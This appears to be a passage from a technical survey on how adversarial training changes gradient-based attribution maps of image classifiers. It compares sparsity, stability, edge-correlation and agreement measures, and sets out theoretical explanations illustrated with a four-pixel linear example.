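People usually describe robust models' maps as "cleaner" or "sharper" than those of standard models. Researchers have replaced those words with measures of how concentrated a map is, how much it changes when the image changes slightly, how large its values are, how closely it follows the image's edges, and how well the maps of separate networks agree. These measures don't always lead to the same conclusion, and none directly measures which features a model uses.

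### Sparsity

A map is sparse when a few pixels hold most of its total. The usual measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. To compute it, take the absolute values of the map's d entries, sort them from the smallest, v₁, to the largest, v_d, and work out

G = 1 − 2 · Σₖ (vₖ / Σⱼ vⱼ) · (d − k + 0.5) / d

The formula multiplies each entry's share of the total by a weight that falls as the entries get larger. In the four-pixel map (1, 1, 2, 4), the shares are 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The products add up to 0.34375, so G = 1 − 2 × 0.34375 = 0.3125.

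The table compares the Gini index with two alternatives. Hoyer sparsity is (√d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂) / (√d − 1), where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖v‖₂ the Euclidean length. Thresholded sparsity is the share of entries below a fixed cut-off, here 1.5.

| Map | Gini index | Hoyer sparsity | Thresholded sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| (1, 1, 2, 4) | 0.3125 | 0.29 | 50% |
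| (10, 10, 20, 40) | 0.3125 | 0.29 | 0% |
| (0, 0, 0, 4) | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |

Thresholded sparsity depends on scale, and it gives the perfectly flat map the top score. Robust models have much smaller gradients than standard ones, so a fixed cut-off would make their maps look sparser even if the values were no more concentrated. The Gini index and Hoyer sparsity don't depend on scale.

If a fraction p of a map's pixels share the total attribution equally and the rest have none, the map's Gini index is 1 − p. Pure Gaussian noise has an index of about 0.41, so a map at 0.5 is only slightly more concentrated than noise.

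Bhusal and colleagues report the following changes from standard to adversarial training. Accuracy under attack is the share of pictures that the network still labels correctly after a PGD attack.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ training budget | Gini, input gradient | Gini, integrated gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 9.5% → 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.71 | 4.8% → 54.3% |
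| ImageNette | 1/255 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.66 | 1.6% → 12.2% |

The CIFAR-10 change is substantial, like going from a map in which 51% of the values share the total equally to one in which 32% do. On ImageNette the index barely moved, but this is a poor test of whether the effect holds for larger images, because the "robust" network there resisted few attacks and its budget was about 25 times smaller.

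Integrated gradients start out sparser on all three datasets and gain less on the first two. Part of their sparsity comes from the images, because black pixels score zero when the baseline is black. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, therefore compared models mainly by their improvement over a standard model. They had earlier used the Gini index on attribution maps and found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 0.081 and the network lost only 0.57 percentage points of accuracy, so lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the gain.

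The experiments also included a control, standard training with an ℓ1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights. This penalty pushes many weights towards zero, which might be enough to make the maps sparse. In logistic regression on two tabular datasets, it made the maps about as sparse as adversarial training did. In the image networks, it raised the Gini index by only 0.003 to 0.022, so sparse maps from deep networks are not simply a result of sparse weights.

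Lunk and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 whether the effect needs a particular norm. Hoyer sparsity rose with the ℓ∞ budget, and the measurements varied little over five seeds. Under ℓ2 training, sparsity stayed about the same and fell slightly at larger budgets, although the models became more robust. Sparse maps therefore result from ℓ∞ training, for reasons related to that norm's geometry, and not from robustness in general. The published ImageNet networks showed the same rise with the ℓ∞ budget. The largest ℓ∞ budgets give the sparsest maps by this measure, although the maps for very small budgets already look sparse when displayed.

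"Sparse" is a relative term here. In the ImageNet network that Lunk and colleagues examined most closely, most gradient values were close to zero, but very few were exactly zero. In the small two-layer networks they trained to tell frogs from ships, adversarial training raised Hoyer sparsity from 0.12 to 0.20, while Gaussian noise of the same size would score about 0.21.

Sparsity can change without a change in features. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in ordinary pictures. A classifier with score 2x₁ and one with score x₁ + x₂ then give every ordinary picture the same score, but their gradients are (2, 0) and (1, 1), with Gini indices of 0.5 and 0. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, though rarely identical, so the concern applies to real images too. The index also ignores position, so a network that uses only the duck's pixels and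 one that uses only the water's could have equally sparse maps.

### An exception on traffic signs

Adversarial training doesn't always make maps sparser, even under ℓ∞. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-16 networks on American traffic signs (the LISA dataset) and German ones (GTSRB), with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. They computed input gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps. Adversarial training lowered the Gini index by 0.03 to 0.05 on the American signs, where the maps also looked noisier than the standard network's, but raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 on the German signs.

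They attribute the noisier maps to the low resolution of the pictures. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Bhusal and colleagues, whose largest gains came on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where pictures are only 28 or 32 pixels wide. The small budget may also explain the noise. With a budget of 0.1, the maps for the American signs looked sparser, and accuracy fell from 97% to 93%. But a ResNet-18 trained on the same signs with that budget still had a Gini index 0.01 to 0.03 below that of its standard counterpart. Differences this small could also come from the choice of seed.

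The same experiments show that the Gini index can differ greatly from how sparse a map looks to people. Suwal and colleagues also pruned networks, removing some of their weights or whole filters. They judged the pruned networks' maps to be much sparser and easier to understand, but the index mostly stayed the same. When they removed whole filters before training, it fell by 0.21 to 0.25 on the American signs. A tidy map therefore doesn't necessarily have concentrated values, and a paper can't establish both properties by reporting only one.

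### Stability

A map is stable if it changes little when the picture changes. Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to pictures, kept the noisy versions that did not change the predicted label, and used the structural similarity index to compare the maps before and after adding noise. Adversarial training made these maps more similar on all three datasets.

It made them worse on relative output stability, one of several measures from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. This measure compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output:

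ROS = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, c)

Here φ is the map, z the list of logits, and x′ any picture close to x that gets the same label. The division by φ(x) works entry by entry, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A lower value means a more stable map. For input gradients, adversarial training raised the value from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that robust models' maps can fluctuate even when their outputs hardly change.

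A less worrying explanation is that adversarial training shrinks the formula's denominator, because it is meant to keep outputs such as the logits steady. Suppose that noise changes a standard model's map by a relative amount of 1 and its logits by 2, while it changes a robust model's map by 0.5 and its logits by 0.5. The robust map changes half as much, but its ROS is 1, compared with 0.5 for the standard model. Sparse maps also score badly because the numerator divides by their near-zero entries. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 adds a relative change of 1, compared with 0.2 for a pixel that goes from 0.5 to 0.6. Reporting the changes in the map and the logits separately would show how much of the effect is real.

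There is still a sound reason why a steady output doesn't guarantee a steady map. For a one-layer model with score H(w·x), Bhusal and colleagues derive the bound

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ sup|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

where φ is the input gradient and H″ is the second derivative of H. The map's stability depends on how sharply the score curves. A score with many tiny bends can stay almost constant while its gradient swings back and forth.

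Their remedy is to smooth the network's internal signals during adversarial training. After the first block of layers, they insert a step that blurs each feature map (the grid of values a layer produces), mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. This lowered ROS from 13.12 to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.88 to 2.77 on ImageNette, with almost no change in sparsity. On CIFAR-10, ROS barely changed, from 2.55 to 2.54. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNette pictures fell from 70.8% to 66.6%. The extra step also changes the architecture, so comparing a smoothed network with a standard one no longer isolates the effect of adversarial training.

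Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision then rated input-gradient maps from 1 to 5, without being told which network had produced each map. They rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Training | Sufficient information | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
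| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Students often called the standard maps too noisy and the adversarial ones sharper but incomplete. The study is good evidence about which maps people like, but it can't show which are correct, because the students had no way to know what the networks had used. Stability doesn't show that a map is correct either, because a method that drew the same outline whatever the network did would be perfectly stable.

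### Size

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the gradient of the loss on 10,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. The mean ℓ1 norm was 3,013 for a standard ResNet-50 and 56.8 for a robust one, a ratio of 53. For Swin transformers, a family of vision transformers, the ratio was about 104 in the base size and 71 in the large size. Preprocessing can account for a factor of about four, which is far too small to explain these ratios.

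The gap is close to what adversarial training asks for. Near a picture, the most that an ℓ∞ adversary can raise the loss is approximately

ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

so a network can't resist small attacks unless this norm is small. But size carries no information about which pixels matter.

A small loss gradient on a single picture is weak evidence that a network is robust, because high confidence also flattens the loss. The standard ResNet-50 withstood a 10-step PGD attack on only 0.25% of the pictures, about 25 of them. Its mean gradient norm on those pictures was 0.03, far below the robust network's 11.8 on the pictures where it withstood the attack, probably because the standard network was extremely confident about those few.

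### Edges

To test whether maps follow outlines, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed edge strength at each pixel as the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. They then correlated the logarithm of edge strength with the logarithm of the map for Swin transformers trained in four ways. Accuracy under attack in the table was measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

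| Training | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 |
| Small gradients on unaltered pictures | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.2% | +0.56 |
| Gradients aligned with edges | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.61 |

The change of sign means that the standard network's gradients tend to be larger in flat areas of the picture, while the robust network's tend to be larger at edges. Because the correlation uses logarithms, a tenfold difference between two very faint pixels counts as much as a tenfold difference between two bright ones. The correlation therefore describes the whole map, including its faint background, and not just the pixels that stand out.

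A high score also doesn't show that a network relies on shape, because the calculation includes edges anywhere in the picture. A network that relied on the stripes in a tabby cat's fur could score highly, and so could one that relied on the shoreline behind a duck. An edge detector's output would correlate perfectly, even though it doesn't depend on any network.

The small-gradient model is the most useful part of this experiment for comparing training methods, because it shows that a network can produce edge-following maps without training on attacked pictures. Its training loss added a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient to the ordinary loss. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is within a percentage point of the adversarially trained network's, and its maps have the same correlation with edges to three decimal places.

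Adding a small-gradient model as a third arm helps separate possible causes. If interventions show that the small-gradient and adversarial models are both biased toward some feature, training on adversarial images isn't necessary for that bias. If only the adversarial model has it, small gradients alone aren't enough to produce it. However, the third arm can't separate the effect of small gradients from that of robustness, because the small-gradient model is also robust.

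The two models' gradients also differ from each other. The adversarially trained network's gradients have more values very close to zero, almost entirely in the green colour channel, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could not determine why. A comparison restricted to correctly labelled pictures would miss a second difference. On pictures that it mislabels, the adversarially trained network has mostly large gradients, while many of the small-gradient model's stay small.

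The penalty also works badly with ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached only 16.9% accuracy on unaltered images when it used ReLU, compared with 60.3% when it used GELU, a smooth alternative. All the models in such a comparison, including the standard one, should therefore use the same smooth activation function.

The fourth model in the table tests the reverse effect, whether aligning gradients with edges makes a model more robust. Its training rewarded gradients that pointed in the same direction as the edge map, without penalizing their size. That alone raised accuracy under attack from zero to 35%, so the link between edges and robustness is more than a side effect of adversarial training. But this model's gradients followed edges more closely than those of the adversarially trained model, and it was much less robust, so models with higher edge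 correlation are not always more robust.

### Agreement between networks

If robust training leads different networks to rely on similar pixels, their maps should agree. Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability* using Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two maps rank all pixels in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. If two four-pixel maps differ only in the order of their top two pixels, the correlation is 0.8.

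They trained networks with two standard optimisers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and with two forms of adversarial training, PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which finds its attack in a single step. They compared the networks' maps using six attribution methods on three datasets of everyday objects and animals, CIFAR-10, STL-10 and RIVAL-10.

Averaged over thousands of pictures, the PGD and FGSM maps agreed with each other more strongly than the Adam and SGD maps did. Agreement between a standard and an adversarially trained network was weak. When Santos and colleagues repeated the test with two other architectures, the pattern held in almost all cases. Networks with different architectures also agreed more after adversarial training than after standard training, except when the maps came from Grad-CAM. The team then compared scores inside and outside the main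 object, which is relevant to whether robust models rely on backgrounds.

Sparsity probably does not explain the high agreement among robust maps. Near-zero pixels are ranked almost at random, which should lower the rank correlation between sparse maps. The weak agreement between robust and standard maps is harder to interpret, because disagreement within each group also lowers it. As with seeds, it should be compared with the geometric mean of the two within-group correlations.

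The two pairs are also not equivalent. Adam and SGD are different optimisers for the same loss, whereas PGD and FGSM are different ways of attacking the images, here with the same budget. Using several seeds for each method would measure agreement within each group more fairly.

Santos and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the agreement, based on a result by Etmann and colleagues. For a linear classifier, robustness at a picture depends on how well the gradient lines up with the picture, so two equally robust models must have equally well-aligned gradients. Santos and colleagues conclude that the gradients must be similar, but equal alignment with a single picture doesn't guarantee this. If the picture is (1, 0), the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally aligned with it but perpendicular to each other. The argument holds only if the models are equally robust at every possible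 picture, and similar average accuracy under attack doesn't establish that.

They also took more informative measurements inside the networks, computing integrated gradients for the values at successive layers instead of for the pixels. The maps for the PGD and FGSM networks already agreed well at the pixels, and their agreement rose moderately in later layers. The maps for the Adam and SGD networks agreed much less at the pixels, but almost as well by the last layers. Two standard networks can therefore have very different pixel maps even when similar locations are important in their late layers. Agreement is easier in late layers because their grids are coarse, but the result still suggests that a difference between pixel maps may not reflect a difference in the objects or parts that the networks recognise.

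## Why the training objective changes the map

Mądry and colleagues designed adversarial training to keep predictions stable, but it also changes gradient-based attribution maps, even though its objective doesn't include them. The most damaging perturbation depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so training that limits the damage also limits the gradient. For a linear classifier, the exact relationship follows from simple algebra.

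### The penalty in a linear classifier

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of the score w·x, where x is the picture and w holds one weight per pixel. The input gradient of the score is w for every picture. The margin y·w·x is positive when the prediction is right, and the usual losses fall as the margin grows.

An ℓ∞ adversary lowers the margin most by moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. This costs ε|wᵢ| for pixel i, and ε times the sum of the absolute weights in total. An ℓ2 adversary does best by moving the picture straight against w, which costs ε times the Euclidean length of w. An ℓ1 adversary spends its whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight. In general,

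worst-case margin = y·w·x − ε‖w‖_q

where the adversary's norm is ℓp and its dual, ℓq, satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Training against an ℓ∞ adversary therefore penalises the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, while training against an ℓ2 adversary penalises its ℓ2 norm.

The table compares two sets of weights for a four-pixel picture, x = (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with label +1 and ε = 0.3. Both sets give the same margin on the unaltered picture.

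| | w = (1, 0, 0, 0) | w = (0.571, 0.286, 0.286, 0.286) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the unaltered picture | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case, ℓ∞ adversary | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Worst case, ℓ2 adversary | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Worst case, ℓ1 adversary | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The sparse map has the better worst case under ℓ∞ perturbations, but the dense map does under ℓ2 perturbations. Because the two margins are equal before perturbation, each ranking holds for every ε above zero.

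A tiny budget can therefore determine which of several equally good solutions training finds. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for regression with more parameters than data points. When the budget is below a threshold, adversarial training finds the solution of smallest norm among those that fit the data exactly. If the four-pixel classifier is trained with squared error to output exactly 1, the threshold under ℓ∞ is ε = 1, and any smaller positive budget leads to (1, 0, 0, 0). At ε = 0, infinitely many weight vectors fit equally well, so the result depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. This would explain why the ImageNet maps approach a sparse map as the budget shrinks but turn noisy at exactly zero.

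In the table, the ℓ∞ adversary favours a sparse map because the first pixel is brighter than the others. If all four pixels equalled 1, any non-negative weights that add up to 1 would give the same margin and have the same ℓ1 norm, so concentrating the weight on one pixel would bring no advantage.

### One-layer networks

Chalasani and colleagues worked out how the ℓ1 penalty affects the training of one-layer networks. When such a network trains on an attacked picture, each weight changes by an amount proportional to

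y·xᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ)

The first term moves the weight in the direction that the feature predicts the label, and the second moves it towards zero. With a budget of 0.3, the second term is stronger if the feature's average agreement with the label, E[y·xᵢ], is 0.1, but a feature with an agreement of 0.5 can keep its weight. Standard training has no second term, so many weak features can keep sizeable weights.

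Their theorem makes this precise for the average change in a group of features that are independent of all the others once the label is known. It describes a single training step, not the final weights, and the independence condition fits photographs poorly because neighbouring pixels resemble each other whatever the label. Within these limits, the result describes a change in which features the model uses, not just in how the map looks.

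Sparse weights also produce sparse integrated gradients in these networks. If the output F depends only on w·x, the attribution of pixel i relative to the baseline x′ is

(F(x) − F(x′)) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ / Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)wⱼ

so a pixel with zero weight gets zero attribution. For the four-pixel picture and a black baseline, the sparse weights give the first pixel the entire attribution, and the dense weights give it 57%. The first pixel has only 40% of the total in the dense gradient map, so multiplying by the picture has made the map more concentrated.

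Another of their theorems shows that, for one-layer networks with a convex loss, adversarial training is the same as standard training with a penalty on attributions. The penalty is the largest total absolute attribution of the loss when integrated gradients are computed between the picture and any other inside the budget. The two are the same because integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the change in the loss. For the adversary's best move, the attributions all have the same sign, so their absolute values add up to the increase in the loss.

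Penalising the absolute size of the weights barely made deep networks' maps sparser. This may be because a deep network's gradient, unlike a linear model's, is not simply a list of weights. Adversarial training instead penalises the gradient itself.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

In October 2026, Lunk and colleagues extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two labels, 0 and 1. Their objective is

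average loss + ε · TV_ε(f) + λ · (sum of squared weights)/2

where f is the network's score. The middle term, a form of total variation, is the average distance that the adversary can push the score towards the wrong label. For a picture labelled 0, this distance is the largest score within the budget minus the score of the unaltered picture. If the loss is the absolute error |f(x) − y| and the scores lie between 0 and 1, the first two terms add up to the adversarial loss exactly. With other losses the objective is a variant of adversarial training.

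The middle term is again ε‖w‖_q for a linear score, and for a nonlinear score it approaches ε times the average dual norm of the gradient as ε shrinks. The last term is weight decay, which is commonly added to training to discourage large weights.

The theorem concerns the best networks for this objective as the number n of training pictures and the number of hidden units grow, while ε and λ shrink at suitable rates. One permitted choice is n hidden units, with ε and λ both equal to n^(−1/3). Some subsequence of these networks then converges to a classifier that has the lowest expected loss possible for this type of function. Among all such classifiers, under ℓ∞ attacks, the limit minimises

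E‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · [f]

Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and [f] is the Barron semi-norm, the smallest weight-decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network could compute f. Accuracy takes priority, and the choice among equally accurate classifiers depends partly on the gradient's ℓ1 norm.

A two-dimensional example shows how the training objective affects the boundary between two labels. In the middle of a square, the labels are equally likely, so no classifier can do better than guess there, and the data do not favour one boundary through that region over another. Outside the middle, each label is 90% likely on one of the two sides. Standard training produced a jagged boundary through the middle. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced one with pieces parallel to the axes, where the score depends on only one of the two inputs. Training against ℓ2 attacks produced a roughly diagonal one, so both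 inputs mattered.

The theorem shows which norm the limiting classifier minimises, but not how sparse its gradients are. Lunk and colleagues infer sparsity from the well-known tendency of ℓ1 penalties to produce it. Weight decay can favour dense weights instead. For a linear classifier, the quantity to minimise is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. In the four-pixel example with α = 1, this is 2 for the sparse weights and 2.18 for the dense ones. With α = 2, the values are 3 and 2.94, so the dense weights give the lower value.

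The proof also requires weight decay and the adversarial term to shrink at the same rate, and it doesn't cover deeper networks. Lunk and colleagues expect a similar result for the original form of adversarial training, which uses the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the score, but they have not proved it.

Their experiments cover much more than the proof does. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with the same weight decay at every ℓ∞ budget, and measured the gradients of the published ImageNet ResNet-50s. On both datasets, networks trained with small budgets had sparser gradients with a much lower ℓ1 norm than the standard network, but were about as accurate, so lost accuracy can't explain the change.

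A lower ℓ1 norm is weak support for the theory, since any training that shrinks the whole gradient will lower it. Hoyer sparsity is a better test because it ignores the gradient's overall scale. It rose under ℓ∞ training but not under ℓ2 training, as expected from the dual norms, and stronger weight decay alone hardly changed it.

The variant of adversarial training seems to matter little. In the two-layer networks trained to tell frogs from ships, the theorem's objective gave a Hoyer sparsity of 0.22, close to the 0.20 from ordinary adversarial training.

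Lunk and colleagues also drew maps for wrong labels. For a photograph of a hummingbird, they computed the gradients of the scores for "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The standard network's maps were noise, and the robust networks' maps were again sparser and more structured. A sparse, structured map therefore doesn't show that the network has found evidence for the label.

### Gradients that resemble the picture

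The sparsity argument doesn't explain why a dog should be visible in the gradient. Etmann and colleagues offer an explanation based on the ℓ2 norm. They define a classifier's robustness at a picture as the distance to the nearest picture with a different predicted label. For a linear classifier this distance is

|w·x| / ‖w‖₂

which is also their measure of alignment between the picture and the gradient. Among pictures of a given length, it depends only on the angle between x and w, and it is largest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the picture.

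The dense map in the four-pixel example is a scaled copy of the image, w = x/1.75. It places the image at an ℓ2 distance of 1.32 from the decision boundary, compared with 1 for the sparse map. So in the linear case, this account and the dual-norm account both imply that an ℓ2 adversary favours a map that looks like the picture, while an ℓ∞ adversary favours one that keeps only the brightest pixel.

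Deep networks follow this rule loosely. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s on ImageNet with gradient penalties of different strengths, and compared robustness with alignment on 1,000 pictures per network. Across the networks, median alignment rose with median robustness, but within a single network the two had no visible relation from picture to picture. The gradient also pointed against the picture about as often as with it, but the alignment measure takes the absolute value and so does not distinguish the two directions. On MNIST, robustness and alignment were closely related from picture to picture, but median alignment levelled off in the most robust networks.

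Etmann and colleagues trace the difference to nonlinearity. A ReLU network's score equals the gradient times the image plus a contribution from its bias terms (constants added at each layer), which the linear rule ignores. On ImageNet, alignment made up less than 55% of their upper bound on robustness in the least robust network and almost 85% in the most robust. They conjecture that the gradient penalty also made these networks more linear.

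In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) give a newer version of the alignment account. They study classifiers in which the gradient of every class score at a training image is a multiple of that image. They prove that such a classifier can be as robust as possible to small ℓ2 changes, under a condition that rules out constant scores.

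Their explanation of why standard training doesn't produce such gradients also suggests a source of speckle. Suppose a network has no bias terms and its gradient contains a part u with u·x = 0. That part adds nothing to the score of x, so the loss on x gives training no reason to remove it. In the four-pixel example, adding 3 × (0, 1, −1, 0) to the dense weights gives

w = (0.571, 3.286, −2.714, 0.286)

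The score on the unaltered picture is still 1, but an ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 0.3 can now push it down to −0.29. Adding noise to the picture, or penalising the gradient directly, makes the useless part increase the training loss, so training tends to remove it.

Gradients most plausibly copy the training images when data are scarce. Walker and colleagues found that alignment fell as they added data augmentation to a small subset of MNIST, and that it rose with network capacity on CIFAR-10. Standard and robust models trained with different augmentation could therefore differ in alignment for reasons unrelated to adversarial training.

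### Gradients and the nearest boundary

A linear classifier's gradient is perpendicular to its single decision boundary. A ReLU network divides the space of images into many small regions and is linear within each, so its decision boundary consists of many flat pieces. The gradient at an image may be perpendicular to a nearby piece, or to the extension of a piece that ends before it comes near the image.

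Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that robust models' gradients are closer to perpendicular ("normal") to nearby decision boundaries than standard models' gradients are. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, then the gradients at an image and at the nearest boundary point differ by at most λ times the distance between them. Robust networks tend to be smooth, so their λ is small, which tightens this limit, but their boundaries are also farther from the image, which loosens it.

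Wang and colleagues used several attacks to search for the decision boundary nearest each image, then measured the distance between the gradients at the image and at the boundary. On ImageNet, this distance averaged 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50, 0.41 for a robust one with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and 2.25 and 1.61 for networks with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The gradients were not scaled to length 1, since two vectors of that length can be at most 2 apart. Robust networks have much smaller gradients, so some of the drop in distance must come from size. The angle between the gradients would be a fairer measure.

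They also propose two attribution methods that work on any network. A boundary-based saliency map is the gradient at the nearest boundary point that the search finds. Boundary-based integrated gradients use that point as the baseline instead of a black image. If standard maps look poor because ordinary gradients miss the nearest boundary, these methods should improve them. The table gives results for 1,500 ImageNet images with a hand-drawn box around the object. Concentration measures how tightly the attribution clusters around its centre.

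| Attribution method | Share inside the box, standard | Share inside the box, robust (ℓ2, 3) | Concentration, standard | Concentration, robust (ℓ2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.92 | 4.10 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.88 | 4.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 3.97 | 4.37 |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 | 4.35 | 5.03 |

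The first two rows count against the simplest version of the account, because moving to the nearest boundary did not help the standard network at all. Wang and colleagues conclude that one piece of the boundary is not enough and that a good map should combine several pieces.

Boundary-based integrated gradients, which combine several gradients, make the standard network's map about as concentrated as the robust network's map from ordinary integrated gradients. Changing the attribution method can therefore have about the same effect on concentration as changing the training. However, the boundary-based method closes only about a quarter of the gap in the share of attribution inside the box. The rest of that gap may reflect a difference between the models, since a correct map of a model that relies on the background should have a low share inside the box.

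### Sensitivity to unrealistic changes

Most possible changes to a photograph's pixels produce an image no camera would record. Realistic pictures form a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all pixel values. At any picture, the classifier's gradient has a part along this surface, which describes how the classifier responds to realistic changes, and a part perpendicular to it, which describes how it responds to unrealistic ones.

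*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* attributes the clean look of robust models' gradients to how little of each gradient points off the manifold of realistic images. It proves that, for very small random noise, the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length equals the share of the squared change in output caused by off-manifold noise. If a model's output barely responds to such noise, its gradient therefore lies almost entirely along the manifold.

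Robust training has no explicit preference between the two directions, since its penalty covers both:

loss + λ‖gradient along the manifold‖² + λ‖gradient off the manifold‖²

A classifier's gradient at an image has two parts, one along the manifold of realistic images and one pointing off it. Because the training images all lie on the manifold, reducing the first part makes it harder to tell the classes apart, while reducing the second doesn't lower accuracy. Robust training should therefore remove sensitivity to unrealistic changes first.

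In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, stronger robust training at first reduced sensitivity to unrealistic image changes, while sensitivity to realistic ones stayed roughly constant. An auto-encoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, estimated the manifold of realistic images, which separated the two kinds of change. At higher strengths, sensitivity to realistic changes fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. This explains why gradients look best at an intermediate strength. The pattern was the same for several ways of making a network robust, although the paper gives no general proof that robust training must behave like this.

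The off-manifold and dual-norm accounts make different predictions in the four-pixel example. Suppose that realistic pictures are all multiples of (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the patch only brightens or fades as a whole. The dense map then lies entirely along the manifold, while the sparse map has 43% of its squared length off the manifold and the noisy map has 97%. Off-manifold robustness would favour the dense map, but training against an ℓ∞ adversary favours the sparse one. The CIFAR-10 experiments used ℓ2 attacks and gradient penalties, for which the two accounts agree, so they can't show which account better describes ℓ∞ training.

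The account also divides a picture's pixels into the signal, which carries information about the label, and the distractor, which doesn't. It includes a proof that an ideal classifier's gradient lies on the signal alone. To test robust models, the experimenters added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. Both the standard and the robust network were less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network. If ducks usually appear on water, however, the water carries information about the label and counts as signal. An ideal classifier may then use the water as a shortcut, and its gradient may mark it.

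### Different maps, same object

Much of what these accounts describe could occur in two models that rely on the same object. Suppose the four pixels form a patch of a bird and brighten and fade together. The table shows how blacking out part of the patch affects the three linear classifiers.

| Weights | Unaltered patch | First pixel black | Second pixel black | Whole patch black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
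| Sparse: (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dense: (0.571, 0.286, 0.286, 0.286) | 1 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Noisy: (0.571, 3.286, −2.714, 0.286) | 1 | 0.43 | −0.64 | 0 |

For any realistic picture, all three models give the same score, and they all lose it when the patch is removed, so they rely on the same part of the bird. But their attribution maps differ. The first has the map that training against an ℓ∞ adversary favours, the second has the map that training against an ℓ2 adversary favours, and the third has a map that standard training does not penalise.

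Each map correctly describes how its classifier responds when a single pixel changes. The noisy classifier is sensitive to its second pixel, and an adversary could exploit that. Speckle in a standard model's map may likewise accurately show how the model responds to changes that never occur in photographs.

Real networks won't match the one-layer result exactly, and adversarial training can also change which features a model uses. Even in the one-layer case, weak features lose their weight, and the same dual norm can affect shortcuts. So the penalty explains part of the visible difference between the maps, but the maps alone don't show how large that part is.

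The penalty does not control every map, either, because it constrains differences between logits, not the gradient of a single logit. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a classifier's gradients to guide image generation, robust classifiers' gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the attack used in training depends on them. This is only partly true, because adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient without changing the attack or the loss.

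Comparing an ℓ∞ model with an ℓ2 model of similar accuracy can help to estimate how much of the difference between maps comes from the penalty. If the two models' maps differ in sparsity but both models respond alike when someone removes an object or a background, the choice of norm probably explains that difference.

The second comparison is between the parts of the standard and robust gradients that lie along the estimated manifold. If those parts are similar and only the remainders differ, the models respond similarly to realistic changes. However, the manifold estimate comes from an auto-encoder, and projecting onto it can make any map look more like a picture. Projecting random noise the same way shows how much of the resemblance comes from the auto-encoder.

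## Checking whether each model's map is faithful

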